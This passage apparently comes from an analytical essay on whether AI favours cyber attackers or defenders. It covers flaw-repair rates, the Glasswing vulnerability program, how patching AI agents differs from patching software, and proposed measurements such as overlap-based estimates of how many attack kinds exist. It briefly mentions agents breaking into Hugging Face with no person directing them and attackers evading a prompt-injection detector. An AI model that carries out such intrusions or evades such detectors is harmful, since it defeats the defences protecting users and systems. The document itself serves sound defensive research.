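Slow repairs undo much of the benefit of finding flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 500. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker is left with about 250 usable flaws. If the defender repairs only 12% of what it finds, the attacker is left with about 470, compared with 500 if the defender had repaired nothing.

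Anthropic calls human review by outside security firms the limiting step. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

Verifying findings before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes his own much smaller AI-assisted search, in which all 120 findings were verified before being reported. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He also notes that VulnCheck, the sharpest critic of Glasswing, sells vulnerability data.

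VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, while only 15 more were marked as fixed. VulnCheck treats this as a failure and suggests that other people are finding the same flaws first. If so, automated searches overlap, which favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But some duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated findings, and overlap helps defenders only if somebody fixes the flaws.

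### Where agents differ from software

AI agents are harder to defend than software in one respect. A software patch usually removes a particular flaw completely, while training an agent only makes a kind of attack less likely to work.

Agents that run on hosted models are easier to update because customers don't have to install anything. Outsiders also can't compare the old and new weights to see what changed. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.

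Developers can also turn successful attacks into training data without waiting for a volunteer to read a report, which shortens the time between finding and fixing flaws in the model itself. This doesn't speed up fixes to a customer's tools and permissions, where somebody has to understand each problem and change the setup, much as a software maintainer does.

### What researchers conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, leaves open whether AI favours attackers or defenders. It concludes that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks and shift the balance in "sometimes unpredictable ways". For example, both sides can use a tool that finds software flaws. According to Inside Privacy, the report also warns that restricting harmful uses can slow defensive work.

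It held that fully autonomous cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps without people, TechInformed reported at the time. That judgement already looked outdated five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no person directing the attack.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) offers a way to measure the balance. It defines a ratio, R:

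R = extra insecurity from one more unit of the attacker's AI / insecurity removed by one more unit of the defender's AI

Defence has the advantage when R is below 1. But R changes as both sides invest, partly because the attacker's AI can make the defender's AI less effective, which matters more the more the defender has invested in that AI. For example, an attacker who learns to evade a detector such as PIGuard can make a large investment in it almost worthless. A fixed limit on permissions should be less affected.

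*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, because the aim should be to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for a government deciding what research to fund, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to let its agent make payments. The company needs at least a rough estimate of how often attacks will succeed and whether that rate is rising or falling.

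### Measurements that would decide the question

| Measurement | Result that would favour defenders | Result that would favour attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one working attack on each new model, using the best attacker available at the time | Rises | Falls |
| Kinds of attack found by two independent teams | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| Success of related attacks after a repair | Falls almost as much as for the repaired attack | Hardly changes |
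| Time until a repair is in use | Shorter than the time attackers take to reuse the attack | Longer |
| Successful attacks per million real agent tasks | Falls | Rises |

For the first measurement, testers have to improve the attacker along with the model. If they used the same attacker every year, defenders would appear to be winning even if real attackers were improving faster.

The second could show whether the supply of attacks is finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested using data on how often automated tools find the same flaws. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ kinds of attack and have m in common, the total is roughly

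N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams each found 30 kinds of attack and 20 were the same, the estimated total would be about 45. If only 3 were the same, the estimate would be about 300, and most kinds would still be unknown to both teams. The estimate would be too low if the teams used similar models, because they would tend to find the same attacks and miss the same ones. A fair test would therefore pair teams that work differently, such as human contestants and an automated red-teamer, and repeat the count after each round of repairs.
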